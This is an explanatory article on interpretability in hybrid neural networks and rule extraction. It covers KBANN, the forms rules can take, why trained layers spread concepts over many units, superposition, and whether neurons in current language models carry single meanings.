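# Interpretability of Hybrid Neural Networks and Rule Extraction from Distributed Representations

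## What a hybrid network is and what it means to read one

A hybrid neural network combines ordinary trainable layers, which learn from examples, with layers that carry out operations whose fixed meaning a person can state, such as AND, OR or NOT. Designers add these operations so that people can see why the network gave a particular answer. Rule extraction is the related attempt to recover such reasons, as if-then rules, from a trained network, whether or not its designers meant it to be interpretable. The two subjects overlap because the trainable part of a hybrid network is usually as opaque as any other neural network, so a clear rule in one layer may combine quantities that nobody has interpreted.

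### One unit in numbers

The smallest part of a neural network is the unit. A unit takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the total through a fixed curve called the activation function. Take a unit with three inputs that should decide whether a car must stop. The inputs stand for a pedestrian on the road, a red light and a green light, and each is 1 or 0. Suppose the weights start at 0.5, 0.2 and −0.4, and the constant at 0.1. A pedestrian steps out while the light is green, so the inputs are 1, 0 and 1:

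0.5 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 − 0.4 × 1 + 0.1 = 0.2

A common activation function is the logistic curve, 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), which maps any sum s to a value between 0 and 1. For s = 0.2 it gives 0.55, which is only slightly closer to "stop" (1) than to "go" (0).

The right answer was 1. Training needs a loss function, a number that grows as the output gets worse. The usual one here is cross-entropy, which gives −ln 0.55, or about 0.60. Gradient training moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. For this unit, each weight changes by the error (1 − 0.55 = 0.45) times that weight's input, times a step size. With a step size of 1, which is large but keeps the sums simple, the weights become 0.95, 0.2 and 0.05 and the constant 0.55. The same scene now yields an output of 0.82 and a loss of 0.19. The red-light weight has not moved, because its input was 0. The green-light weight used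 to count against stopping and now counts slightly in favour of it, only because the light happened to be green in this scene. Correcting that will take further examples. In a network of many layers, an algorithm called backpropagation passes the error backwards so that weights far from the output are corrected too.

A linear layer computes several weighted sums of the same inputs and adds a constant to each. It is written y = Wx + b, where each row of W holds the weights of one sum and b holds the constants. An activation function follows the layer. Without one between them, two linear layers would be equivalent to a single linear layer, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum.

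Some settings of the weights are easy to read. With weights 4, 4 and 0 and a constant of −2, a pedestrian alone brings the sum to 2 and the output to 0.88, and so does a red light alone. With neither, the sum is −2 and the output is 0.12, so the unit computes "pedestrian OR red light". With a constant of −6, it computes AND instead. But gradient training doesn't steer weights towards such tidy values, and with several layers it can also spread a single meaning over many units. This is called a distributed representation, as opposed to a local one, in which one unit stands for one concept.

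### Where the linear layers sit

A readable layer avoids the problem of untidy weights because its operation is fixed in advance. The values it combines are its operands. How much a reader learns from the layer depends on where the linear layers are, and they can take three positions.

The neural layers of a hybrid network can come before the readable layer and compute its operands. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) describes a driving task in which a neural network turns a dashcam image into yes-or-no concepts for green lights, red lights and pedestrians. An inference layer then applies the traffic rule of stopping if there is a pedestrian or a red light. Anyone can read this rule, but people chose the names "pedestrian" and "red light", and training on stop-or-go labels alone does not guarantee that each operand responds to the thing it is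 named after.

Linear layers can also form a second path to the answer, parallel to the readable part, usually to improve accuracy. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, start from the concept bottleneck model, which first predicts concepts such as "whiskers" and "tail" and then predicts "cat" from those concepts only. The concepts seldom cover everything the task requires, which lowers accuracy, so designers add a sidechannel that carries further information around them. *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) describes a simple version, also called "hybrid", which freezes the trained concept path and then fits a linear predictor to its errors. A user can remove the extra predictor to see how well the concepts do alone. Debot and Marra use a similar comparison to score a model by the share of inputs on which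 its answer stays the same when the sidechannel no longer depends on the input.

In the remaining position, the linear layer comes after the readable layers and weighs their results. *Learning Interpretable Rules for Scalable Data Representation and Classification* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes one such network, the Rule-based Representation Learner. It cuts continuous inputs into yes-or-no features, passes them through layers of AND and OR, and ends in one linear layer that gives every rule a weight for or against each class. The reader knows what each rule means and only has to add up the weights. This is easy with five rules, but with five hundred, many small weights can together outweigh a large one, and no single rule explains the answer.

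These positions can occur together. A concept bottleneck model often has a deep network before the concepts and a linear layer after them.

Debot and Marra distinguish two kinds of interpretability, and reading any hybrid network in full requires both. A model has functional interpretability if a person can follow the function that computes its answer from its intermediate values. It has representation interpretability if those intermediate values themselves mean something to a person. In their example, a model has one sidechannel unit with a linear layer on top. If the unit already encodes the answer, the reader can trace the answer to that unit but learns nothing about why the model gave it. A model can also have representation interpretability without functional interpretability, if it uses only named concepts but combines them in a deep network that nobody can follow.

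### The forms a rule can take

A rule is a statement of the form "if these conditions hold, then this output", where the conditions refer to named inputs or features. Later sections use several variants.

| Form | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| If-then rule | Conditions joined by AND, with one conclusion | If red light and not emergency, then stop |
| DNF (disjunctive normal form) | An OR of ANDs | Stop if (red light AND NOT emergency) OR pedestrian |
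| M-of-N rule | Fires when at least M of N conditions hold | If at least 2 of {red light, siren, brake lights ahead} hold, then stop |
| Rule list | If-then rules tried in order | If pedestrian, stop; else if emergency, go; else if red light, stop; else go |
| Decision tree | Questions whose answers lead to further questions | Pedestrian? Yes: stop. No: red light? Yes: stop. No: go |
| Fuzzy formula | Logic over degrees of truth from 0 to 1 | Pedestrian 0.9, red light 0.2: their OR is 1 − 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.92 |

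Disjunctive normal form (DNF) is the natural form of an unordered rule set, which gives a positive answer if any of its rules matches. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, note that researchers have not agreed on a definition of an interpretable model, but that most accept rules and trees as comprehensible if they are small.

A rule's size depends heavily on the form it is written in. The M-of-N rule in the table becomes three ANDs in DNF, one for each pair of conditions. In a worse case from Wang and colleagues, an AND of ten ORs, each over two conditions, grows from 20 conditions to 10,240 in DNF, because it becomes 1,024 ANDs of ten conditions each. The two versions agree on every input, but the DNF is much harder to read.

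Fuzzy formulas matter mostly because of training. A true AND jumps between 0 and 1, so it offers no slope for gradient training to follow. *Silicon Aware Neural Networks* (2026) describes the common remedy, in which the product a₁ × a₂ replaces AND. The product agrees with AND when both operands are exactly 0 or 1 and changes smoothly in between. In the networks it describes, each node also has to settle on one of the 16 possible two-input gates (two yes-or-no inputs have four combinations, and a gate can answer each of them in two ways). During training a node holds a probability for every gate, and afterwards it keeps only the likeliest. Wang and colleagues soften an AND over many candidate conditions instead, by multiplying together one factor per condition:

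AND(h, w) = ∏ⱼ (1 − wⱼ(1 − hⱼ))

Here hⱼ is the truth of condition j, and wⱼ, also between 0 and 1, measures how strongly the condition belongs to the rule. The factor is 1 when wⱼ = 0, so the condition has no effect, and it equals hⱼ when wⱼ = 1. Rounding every w to 0 or 1 after training turns the rule into an ordinary AND over a definite list of conditions. This rounding may also reduce accuracy, a loss called the discretisation gap.

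### Other things called hybrid

The word has at least two other meanings in this literature, and they are easy to confuse with the one used here.

In one sense of "hybrid", a gate sends each input either to a simple model, such as a rule list, or to a black box. Ferry, Laberge and Aïvodji (2023) study such systems in *Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models* and define a system's transparency as the share of inputs that the simple model handles. At a transparency of 70%, seven in ten inputs get a decision with a readable reason, and the other three get a decision without one. *Hybrid Predictive Model* (2019) uses the term in the same way. In a hybrid network, by contrast, linear and readable layers work on the same input, so each answer is partly readable.

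In the other meaning, a hybrid is just a network paired with a separate program. *Combining Symbolic and Neural Learning* (Shavlik, 1994) describes "loosely-coupled" systems, in which neural networks make the low-level decisions and symbolic programs make the high-level ones. Such a pairing can differ from a hybrid network proper only in how it is trained. *Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models* (2025) describes a network that predicts the cost of crossing each cell of a grid and a search algorithm, such as Dijkstra's, that then finds the lowest-cost route. If engineers train the network on known costs and then pass its output to the search, the system is a pairing. If they also use errors in the route to adjust the network's weights, the search acts as a readable layer, and all the questions above apply to its operands.

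### KBANN and the two routes to readable rules

In the early 1990s, the need to read a trained network arose in networks built from rules. Geoffrey Towell, Jude Shavlik and their colleagues at the University of Wisconsin had developed KBANN (Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks). Noordewier, Towell and Shavlik (1990), in *Training Knowledge-Based Neural Networks to Recognize Genes in DNA Sequences*, called it a "hybrid symbolic/connectionist" algorithm, "connectionist" being the older word for neural-network methods. Towell and Shavlik (1994) explained in *Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks* that it was hybrid because it learned from both hand-written rules and classified examples. The network itself consisted entirely of ordinary trainable units that started out as ANDs and ORs.

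KBANN translated each rule into a unit. For "A if B, C, D and not E", it created a unit with a weight of 4 on B, C and D, a weight of −4 on E, and a constant of −10. When B, C and D hold and E does not, the sum is 12 − 10 = 2 and the unit is on, at 0.88. If one of the three is missing, or if E holds, the sum is −2 and the unit is off. When two rules had the same conclusion, each got its own unit, and an OR unit combined them. If the conditions of a three-condition rule and a four-condition rule had fed one unit directly, some mixtures of the two would also have switched it on. KBANN then added links of weight zero between neighbouring layers so that training could pick up conditions missing from the rules, perturbed all the weights slightly, and ran backpropagation. Towell and Shavlik credited McCulloch and Pitts and Kleene with the idea of turning rules into units, and their own contribution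 was to train the resulting network.

KBANN worked well where examples were few. One test was to recognise promoters, short stretches of DNA that precede genes. The starting rules, taken from the biological literature, did not recognise any of the 53 promoters among 106 sequences. After training on about 15 examples, KBANN's error rate was within five percentage points of its level with 80, while a standard network needed more than 50 examples to come close to its best. This advantage faded with more data. On splice junctions, the points where a cell cuts superfluous DNA out of a gene's message, the standard network was two percentage points better with the largest training set.

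Training, however, changed the weights that encoded the biologists' rules and gave weight to links that had carried none, so the rules no longer described the network. In *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*, Towell and Shavlik extracted a new, much shorter set of rules, partly in M-of-N form, from a promoter network of 3,000 links. Their method assumed that training had not significantly shifted the meaning of the units, so that a unit labelled "minus-35 region" before training could keep that label afterwards. They found that this assumption held in the trained KBANN networks they checked, but warned that networks with random starting weights violate the method's assumptions. Shavlik's overview left open whether training should prevent distributed representations from forming.

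Rule extraction from neural networks predates KBANN. El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023) reviewed 89 papers in *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* and dated the first method to 1988. Work was plentiful in the 1990s, then declined, and has recently revived, though most of the methods suit networks with few layers. In *Neural-Symbolic Computing*, d'Avila Garcez, Gori and colleagues (2019) credit KBANN as the first system to combine learning from background knowledge in a neural network with extracting knowledge from it.

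Researchers now pursue readable rules in two ways. One is to train a network and then extract rules meant to describe its behaviour. Decompositional extraction builds the rules unit by unit or layer by layer from the network's weights or hidden activations, while pedagogical extraction fits them using only the network's inputs and outputs. Either way, the rules are a second model, so researchers have to measure their fidelity, which is the share of inputs from a stated distribution on which the rules give the same output as the network.

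The other approach is to build a network that is itself a set of readable rules. Perreault, Inoue and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Logic Networks for Interpretable Classification*, construct one from AND, OR and NOT with an if-then structure. Suh and Jha (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks*, use a network that converts its inputs to yes-or-no values with trainable thresholds, passes them through layers of two-input gates, and scores each class by counting the gates that support it. They describe such networks as "easier to trust but harder to improve" than conventional ones. To improve them, they borrow from rule extraction, using an ordinary network as a teacher while the logic network trains and then discarding it. On 20 classification tasks with tabular data, the gain varied, up to 15%, and some of the logic networks were more accurate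 than their teachers. A student that is more accurate than its teacher must differ from it on some inputs, so its rules faithfully describe only the student.

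## Why trainable linear layers spread a concept over many units

Unlike the units of a KBANN network, the hidden units of an ordinary network start with random weights and no names. If training left one concept in each unit, a person could name the units afterwards by checking which inputs activate each one. But there is no reason to expect plain training to do this, and a short algebraic argument shows why for purely linear layers.

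### What counts as distributed

By the standard definition, from Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart's *Distributed Representations* (1986), a representation is distributed if each thing the network represents corresponds to a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in the patterns of many things. Smolensky's *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (1988) applied the same two conditions to the concepts people consciously use to describe a task.

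Both conditions are necessary. A hundred units that all switch on for a red light, and for nothing else, meet the first condition but not the second. This code is only redundant, because any one unit gives the same information as all hundred.

*Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (Smolensky, 1990) treats the activity of n units as a point in an n-dimensional space with one axis per unit. A representation assigns a vector in this space to each thing it represents. In a local representation, each vector lies along a single axis and no two things share one. In a distributed representation, the vectors have several non-zero entries and overlap. This definition refers to the unit axes, so it matters whether those axes make any difference to the network.

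A code can be local for one set of concepts and distributed for another. Smolensky's example is NETtalk, a network that learned to pronounce written English. Its input is local, with a separate unit for each letter in each of seven positions. Its output has one unit per phonetic feature, such as "front", "tensed" or "nasal". The vowel in "we" switches on several of these units, so its code is distributed even though a person can interpret each unit.

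Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, distinguishes this harmless case from a harmful one, using coloured shapes borrowed from the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe. With four colours and four shapes, a local code needs 16 units, one for each coloured shape. A second code, which Olah calls composition, needs eight units, one for each colour and one for each shape, and a green square switches on two of them. Some people would call this code sparse, but that word describes only how few units are active at once, not what each unit means. A third code needs only four units, with each of the 16 on-off patterns standing for one coloured shape. Each unit then responds to an arbitrary collection of coloured shapes, and most colours cannot be picked out by any weighted sum of the units. This is an extreme case of what Olah calls superposition.

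Redundancy can also look like distributed coding. *Making Sense Of Distributed Representations With Activation Spectroscopy* (Reing, Ver Steeg and Galstyan, 2025) gives an example with five units, each at 1 or −1, and four inputs. Neither unit 1 nor unit 2 alone carries any information about the output, but their product equals it on every input. Units 3 and 4 each equal the output on their own, so the pair is redundant even though it looks like a joint code. A search for joint codes therefore has to discard every set of units that a simpler set could replace. The search is also large, because any subset of units might carry a feature, and 100 units have more than 10³⁰ subsets.

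### The argument from interchangeable codings

Suppose a linear layer W₁ computes the hidden units from the input, and a second linear layer W₂ computes the output from those units. The argument that training will not produce one unit per concept is as follows.

1. The training loss depends only on the network's outputs.
2. For any invertible matrix A, W₂W₁ = (W₂A⁻¹)(AW₁), so many different hidden codings give exactly the same outputs.
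3. An L2 penalty, which adds the sum of the squared weights to the loss, stays the same when A is a rotation.
4. So nothing in plain training selects the coding with one unit per concept.

Smolensky's 1988 article states the first premise informally: hidden units represent neither inputs nor outputs, so training does not specify what their values should be. The second premise follows from simple algebra, since multiplying W₁ by A replaces the hidden activations h with Ah, and the A⁻¹ in the next layer undoes the change. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) makes the same point about word embeddings, the vectors that represent words inside a language model. Applying a random invertible matrix to the embeddings and its inverse to the weights that follow changes the units completely but leaves the model's outputs the same.

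The L2 penalty is used to keep weights small, and it excludes some codings, such as one that multiplies W₁ by a thousand and divides W₂ by the same number. A rotation, however, preserves the length of every column of W₁ and every row of W₂. The sum of the squared weights is the sum of these squared lengths, so a rotation does not change it.

Equally good codings need not be equally likely to result from training, so the argument also depends on how the weights are initialised and updated. If the starting weights are independent draws from the same normal distribution centred on zero, every rotation of a given start is as likely as the original. Plain gradient descent from a rotated start follows the rotated path to the rotated solution. All rotations of the final coding are therefore equally likely, and very few of them line up with the units. The common optimiser Adam breaks this symmetry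 because it scales the step for each weight separately, but its update rule, like that of gradient descent, contains nothing about concepts.

### Two features rotated by 45 degrees

Take the pedestrian and the red light from the driving example, each 1 or 0, and a network whose output is a braking force of 3 for a pedestrian, 1 for a red light and 4 for both. In the readable version, the first hidden unit holds "pedestrian", the second holds "red light", and the output weights are 3 and 1. Rotating the hidden activations by 45 degrees gives two new units:

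u₁ = (pedestrian − red light) / √2

u₂ = (pedestrian + red light) / √2

The output weights have to rotate too, which turns 3 and 1 into 1.41 and 2.83.

| Pedestrian | Red light | Original units | Rotated units | Output of either network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1, 0 | 0.71, 0.71 | 3 |
| 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | −0.71, 0.71 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 1.41 | 4 |

Both networks give the same output for every input, and the squared output weights add up to 10 in each. A threshold of 0.5 on the first unit gives "pedestrian" in the original network, but no threshold on either unit does so in the rotated one. The value of u₁ is 0 both for an empty scene and for a scene with a pedestrian and a red light, and u₂ is 0.71 when either a pedestrian or a red light appears alone. A threshold of 0.5 on u₂ gives "pedestrian or red light", and the same threshold on u₁ gives "pedestrian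 without a red light".

With two units, a 45-degree rotation is the worst case, and some threshold still works after a smaller one. In general, a threshold on a unit can detect a feature if the unit's weight on that feature is larger than all its other weights combined, ignoring signs. After a random rotation of a hundred features across a hundred units, this almost never happens. The sizes of each unit's hundred weights average about 0.08 and add up to about 8, while the largest is seldom above 0.4.

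The rotation destroys no information. Adding u₁ and u₂ and dividing by √2 recovers "pedestrian" exactly, so the feature is still a direction in activation space. Olah calls this a trivial kind of distributed representation for that reason. But it is trivial only to someone who knows the rotation, and a trained network doesn't come with a description of it.

### Where the argument fails

The loss can depend on more than the network's outputs. Concept bottleneck models are usually trained with concept labels added to the loss, which ties chosen units to specific named concepts.

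A more common exception is an activation function between the two layers, which most networks have. The identity W₂W₁ = (W₂A⁻¹)(AW₁) applies only when nothing stands between them. ReLU, a popular activation function, replaces negative values with 0 and leaves the others unchanged. In the example, a red light alone puts u₁ at −0.71. ReLU changes this to 0, so the braking force is 2 instead of 1.

A change of coding A works with ReLU for all weights and inputs only if ReLU(Az) = A ReLU(z) for every vector z. Setting one entry of z to 1 and the rest to 0 shows that A has no negative entries. Suppose instead that one entry is 1, another is −1, and the rest are 0. On the right-hand side, ReLU removes the −1 before A is applied. On the left, the −1 lowers the value of any new unit that depends on both entries. The two sides are therefore equal for every z only if each new unit depends on a single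 old one. The only allowed changes are then reordering the units and multiplying each by a positive number, neither of which can spread a concept over many units. A particular network may allow other changes, such as mixing units that stay well above zero on every input.

In *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis*, Walker, Humayun and colleagues (2026) describe the role of the axes geometrically. A ReLU network divides its inputs into regions and applies a different linear map in each, and the signs of the individual units determine the region. They also warn against treating every direction in the activations as a feature. Two groups of inputs may separate cleanly along some direction in one layer, but if a later layer maps them to the same point, that direction has no influence on the answer.

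The unit axes of a ReLU layer form what is called a privileged basis, but concepts do not necessarily lie along them. Elhage and colleagues, who use this term, treat such a basis as a minimal condition for asking whether a single neuron is interpretable. Some neurons in image networks respond to one clear feature, such as curves at a certain angle, while others in the same kind of layer respond to several unrelated things.

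Other parts of a network have no activation function of their own. One example is the running vector in a transformer, the design behind current language models. Each block adds its output to this vector, and later blocks read it through linear layers. Rotating the vector, together with every matrix that writes to it or reads from it, leaves the network's outputs unchanged, although some normalisation steps restrict which rotations do this. The original argument therefore holds almost in full for this vector.

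An L1 penalty, which adds up the absolute values of the weights instead of their squares, favours axes that need few non-zero weights. In the braking example, the penalty on the output weights rises from 4 in the readable network to 4.24 in the rotated one, and the penalty on the first-layer weights rises from 2 to 2.83. The favoured axes are the concept axes here only because the inputs were already concepts. If the inputs were pixels, the hidden units with the lowest penalty might just copy single pixels.

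Designers can also apply an L1 penalty to the activations. Suppose the pedestrian and the red light appear independently, each with probability p. The average penalty is then 2p for the readable coding and √2 × p(2 − p) for the rotated one, so the readable coding has the lower penalty when p is below about 0.59 and the higher one above that. The penalty therefore helps a reader only when the features are rare, which is also when a network can store more features than it has units.

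### More features than units

A rotation can mix features without reducing the number of units available to them. Superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has units, is harder to deal with because no rotation can give each feature its own unit.

The smallest symmetrical case has three features in two units. Give each feature an arrow of length 1 in the plane, with 120 degrees between any two:

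w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−1/2, √3/2), w₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2)

The hidden activity is the sum of the arrows for the features that are present. The next layer estimates how strongly a feature is present by taking the dot product of that feature's arrow with this activity. An arrow's dot product with itself is 1, and with either of the others it is cos 120° = −1/2, which is the interference. If only the first feature is present, the three estimates are 1, −1/2 and −1/2, and a ReLU removes the negative ones, which leaves the right answer. With two features present, the estimates after the ReLU are 1/2, 1/2 and 0, so the network identifies the right features at half strength. With all three, the arrows cancel and the activity is the same as for an empty scene. Smolensky had noted in 1990 that n linearly independent patterns need at least n units. Superposition represents more features than there are units,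 so their arrows cannot all be linearly independent, which is why the three arrows here can cancel.

Whether the three-arrow arrangement reduces error depends on how often features occur together. Suppose the three features are equally important and appear independently, each with probability p. A network that stores two of them perfectly and always guesses the average for the third has an expected squared error of p(1 − p). The three-arrow arrangement has an expected squared error of 1.5p²(1 + p), which is smaller whenever p is below 1/3 and about twelve times smaller at p = 0.05.

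Elhage and colleagues demonstrated the effect in trained networks in September 2022. They generated artificial data in which each feature was 0 with a fixed probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. A small network compressed the features into fewer units through a matrix W and was trained to reconstruct them using the transpose of W, a constant for each feature and a ReLU. The loss gave more weight to some features than to others. With 20 features and five units, the network represented the five most important features and ignored the rest when all features were always active. As the researchers made the features rarer, the network represented more of them. At first, it represented pairs of less important features as opposite directions, and later it used more complicated arrangements. Without the ReLU, it represented only the top five, however rare the features were. A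 run with 80 features and 20 units gave similar results.

The experiment showed that superposition can arise from ordinary training, and it offered an explanation for polysemantic neurons, which respond to several apparently unrelated things. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers have found such neurons in both artificial and biological networks. But Elhage and colleagues had defined the toy networks' features themselves, and they said it was very unclear how far the results extend to real networks.

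### What a network gains

A rotated coding is just as good as the readable one, whereas superposition lowers the loss when features are rare. Hinton and colleagues described several advantages of distributed codes as early as 1986.

One reason to spread a concept over many units is capacity. If n units encode a position in k-dimensional space and each covers its own small zone, the number of positions they can distinguish along a line grows only as the kth root of n. In six dimensions, a million units would distinguish about ten. If the zones are large and overlap, the set of active units changes whenever the position crosses the edge of a zone, and accuracy is proportional to n × r^(k−1), where r is the radius of a zone. Doubling the radius in six dimensions makes the code 2⁵ = 32 times more accurate, even though each unit alone locates the position less precisely. As with superposition,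 this works only if few things are present at once. Hinton and colleagues suggested as a rule of thumb that zones should be about as wide as the gaps between the things present.

They also showed that overlapping codes can handle arbitrary pairings, such as those between the spelling of a word and its meaning. In their scheme, each middle unit responds to a set of w words and supports every element of meaning that any of those words has. Each word switches on u such units, and an element counts as present only if all u support it. If a proportion p of all words share a given element, the chance that it appears wrongly is

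f = (1 − (1 − p)^(w−1))^u

With 20 words per set and ten active units per word, the network has half as many middle units as words. The chance of a wrong element is then about 1 in 40 million if p is 0.01, but 23% if p is 0.1.

Generalisation is another advantage. If a network learns that chimpanzees like onions, training changes the weights from all the units active for "chimpanzee". Many of those units are also active for "gorilla", so the network's prediction about gorillas changes too. If it later learns that gibbons and orangutans dislike onions, the weights change so that the prediction depends on the units that distinguish chimpanzees from other apes. A network with one unit per animal would need another mechanism to generalise this way. The drawback is that things with similar patterns tend to have similar effects even when they should not. Hinton and colleagues gave the example of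 a tiny language in which "wig" and "leg" are words but "weg" and "lig" are not. If each unit stands for a single letter in a single position, the two words together use exactly the same units as the two non-words. The combined weighted sum for the words therefore equals that for the non-words, and no threshold can separate them. The network needs units for combinations of letters, such as "wi" and "le".

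Olah argues that capacity and generalisation partly compete. Generalisation comes from composition, where things share meaningful parts, and features that combine freely need one unit each. Superposition adds capacity but depends on most combinations being rare. A network can have some of both if it has many features and only a few are active at a time.

The 1986 chapter's evidence for robustness is a small simulation. Hinton and colleagues trained a network with 20 middle units to link 20 letter strings to randomly chosen meanings, and it reached 99.9% accuracy. The network could have used one unit per word, but each middle unit served many words. With one middle unit removed, it made 140 errors in 10,000 tests. In 83 of those errors, it produced the exact meaning of a different word. With a local code, removing a unit would have lost one of the 20 words entirely, causing about 500 errors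 if the tests covered all words equally. This robustness also makes such a network hard to interpret by removing units, because each removal causes a few errors on several words and doesn't reveal the unit's role.

### What this leaves for rules

Smolensky hypothesised in 1988 that a complete, formal and precise description of intuitive, skilled thought is generally tractable only at the level of the units. Descriptions in terms of concepts would be incomplete, informal or approximate. If the same is true of trained networks, rules over named concepts can describe them only approximately.

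A distributed code can still have a simple structure. Smolensky's tensor product (1990) represents a sequence by multiplying a vector for each item with a vector for its position and adding up the results. Every unit may help represent every item, but if the position vectors are linearly independent, a suitable linear operation recovers the item at any position. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, fitted this formula to small networks that had learned to copy or reverse sequences of six numbers. When they replaced the networks' hidden vectors with vectors built from the formula, the outputs were right 99.97% of the time on average. The formula fit current language models less closely, but it still captured over 60% of the variation for simple sentences. The researchers already knew which items and positions to look for, which someone extracting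 rules from an unfamiliar network usually does not.

In *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks*, Odense and d'Avila Garcez (2020) report that distributed coding had led many researchers to consider rule extraction from the hidden units of large networks a dead end. They tested this by searching for M-of-N rules that describe each unit in terms of the units below it. In the inner layers, they often found no rule that was both short and accurate. In the final classification layer, rules that used as few as 3 of 128 units often matched the network on over 99% of inputs. But each condition in those rules is that a hidden unit's activation exceeds some threshold, and in a distributed code, that condition may not correspond to any concept people can name.

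## Whether neurons in current language models carry single meanings

Rules like Odense and d'Avila Garcez's are readable only if each hidden unit in them stands for something. In 2026, researchers disagreed about whether the hidden units of large language models do. A language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word). Most current models alternate between attention layers, which carry information from one position in the text to another, and MLP (multilayer perceptron) blocks, which process each position separately. An MLP block has two linear layers with an activation function between them, and the "neurons" in this dispute are the hidden units between the two linear layers.

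### The case for a second model

For several years, the standard view was that neurons are the wrong units to read. Turner, Wu and Batson restate this view in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026), writing that each neuron contributes to several features of the computation and that the context determines which. In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata recalls the evidence that had persuaded most of the field, including him. A famous neuron in an image network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In 2023, Anthropic researchers rated the neurons of a small language model for interpretability, and the median neuron scored 0 out of 14. That same year, a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI found that about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by its most generous measure.

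Researchers therefore trained separate models, most often sparse autoencoders, to find better units. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that turns a vector of the language model's activations into a much longer list of numbers, called features, and rebuilds the vector from that list. It is trained to rebuild the vector accurately while keeping nearly all the features at zero on any one input. Researchers hope that each feature, unlike each neuron, will stand for one thing.

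The autoencoders in *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) have about 32,000 features for a vector of 768 numbers. A transcoder uses a similar list of features to predict an MLP block's output from its input, so it can replace the block. Like a set of extracted rules, an autoencoder or transcoder is a second model, and its features may describe the original model badly.

### What makes a neuron fire and what it adds

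Whether a neuron has a single meaning can depend on which end of it a person examines. Most current language models use gated neurons. Each computes two weighted sums of its input, g and u, and in a common design combines them as follows:

a = SiLU(g) × u, where SiLU(g) = g / (1 + e^(−g))

The sum g works as a gate. If g is 3, SiLU(g) is 2.86, so the activation a is 5.72 when u is 2 and −5.72 when u is −2. If g is −3, the gate is almost closed, and the same values of u give activations with a magnitude of only about 0.28. As Shone and Dunlap (2026) explain in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, the neuron then adds its activation times one fixed vector, w, to the running vector. A strongly negative activation adds a large multiple of −w, so many researchers count the two signs of a neuron as separate units, which Cammarata calls poles.

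g and u determine what makes a neuron fire, while w and the later layers determine what the neuron contributes to the output. The two can look very different. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, fires on a text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on another about the author of the fourth Gospel. The texts are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron makes the model more likely to output the token "John".

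Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, use this neuron to argue that earlier work focused too much on when neurons fire. They instead examined what neurons contribute, and tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. In about 1% or fewer of sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. This is a share of cases, so it does not show what share of neurons have only one meaning.

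Shone and Dunlap's result also depends on the J-lens, the method they used to put a neuron's output vector into words. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced the J-lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It estimates how a small change in an intermediate layer affects the model's output, averaged over many positions in many texts. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* that some of these positions are very noisy and corrupt the average.

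For rule extraction, a neuron's single contribution gives the conclusion of a rule but not its condition. The neuron above corresponds roughly to the rule "if the text is about a password cracker or a Gospel author, then make 'John' more likely". The condition is an OR of unrelated cases, and someone writing the rule has to find all of them. The existing automated description of when this neuron fires does not mention John.

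Shone and Dunlap report that facts are still distributed across neurons. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, much as removing one unit from Hinton and colleagues' 1986 network caused only a few errors. The neurons involved generally represented concepts related to the fact, so a person could interpret them individually, even though no single neuron held the fact.

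### Circuits made of neurons

A circuit is a small set of units that accounts for a model's behaviour on some task. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked whether circuits made of neurons need more units than circuits made of sparse-autoencoder features. Their task was subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The parents", for example, the model should prefer "are" to "is", and the score m is the difference between its outputs for the two words. They chose the units using 300 sentence pairs for each of four sentence types and tested them on 40 further pairs.

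To test a circuit, they fixed every unit outside it at its average activation. Faithfulness is then

(m with only the circuit working − m with nothing working) / (m of the whole model − m with nothing working)

Suppose the whole model scores the right verb 4 points above the wrong one. The circuit alone gives a margin of 3.6, and setting every unit to its average gives 0. The circuit's faithfulness is then 3.6/4, or 0.9. A complementary test disables only the circuit, which should also reduce the margin to 0.

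Arora and colleagues traced neurons' poor results in earlier comparisons to two choices. First, earlier researchers had taken the "neurons" from the output of the MLP block, after its second linear layer, where no activation function favours the unit axes. Using the hidden activations instead made circuits about 100 times smaller. Second, the usual method for ranking units by importance averages slopes at several points between two inputs and can be noisy. Arora and colleagues switched to RelP, which holds the nonlinear parts of the network at their current values and needs only one backward pass. With both changes, about 200 neurons gave almost perfect results on both tests, and circuits of neurons were as small as circuits of autoencoder features.

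This experiment measures how few units can account for a behaviour. A unit can count towards a faithful circuit without anyone understanding it, so the result does not show what the 200 neurons mean.

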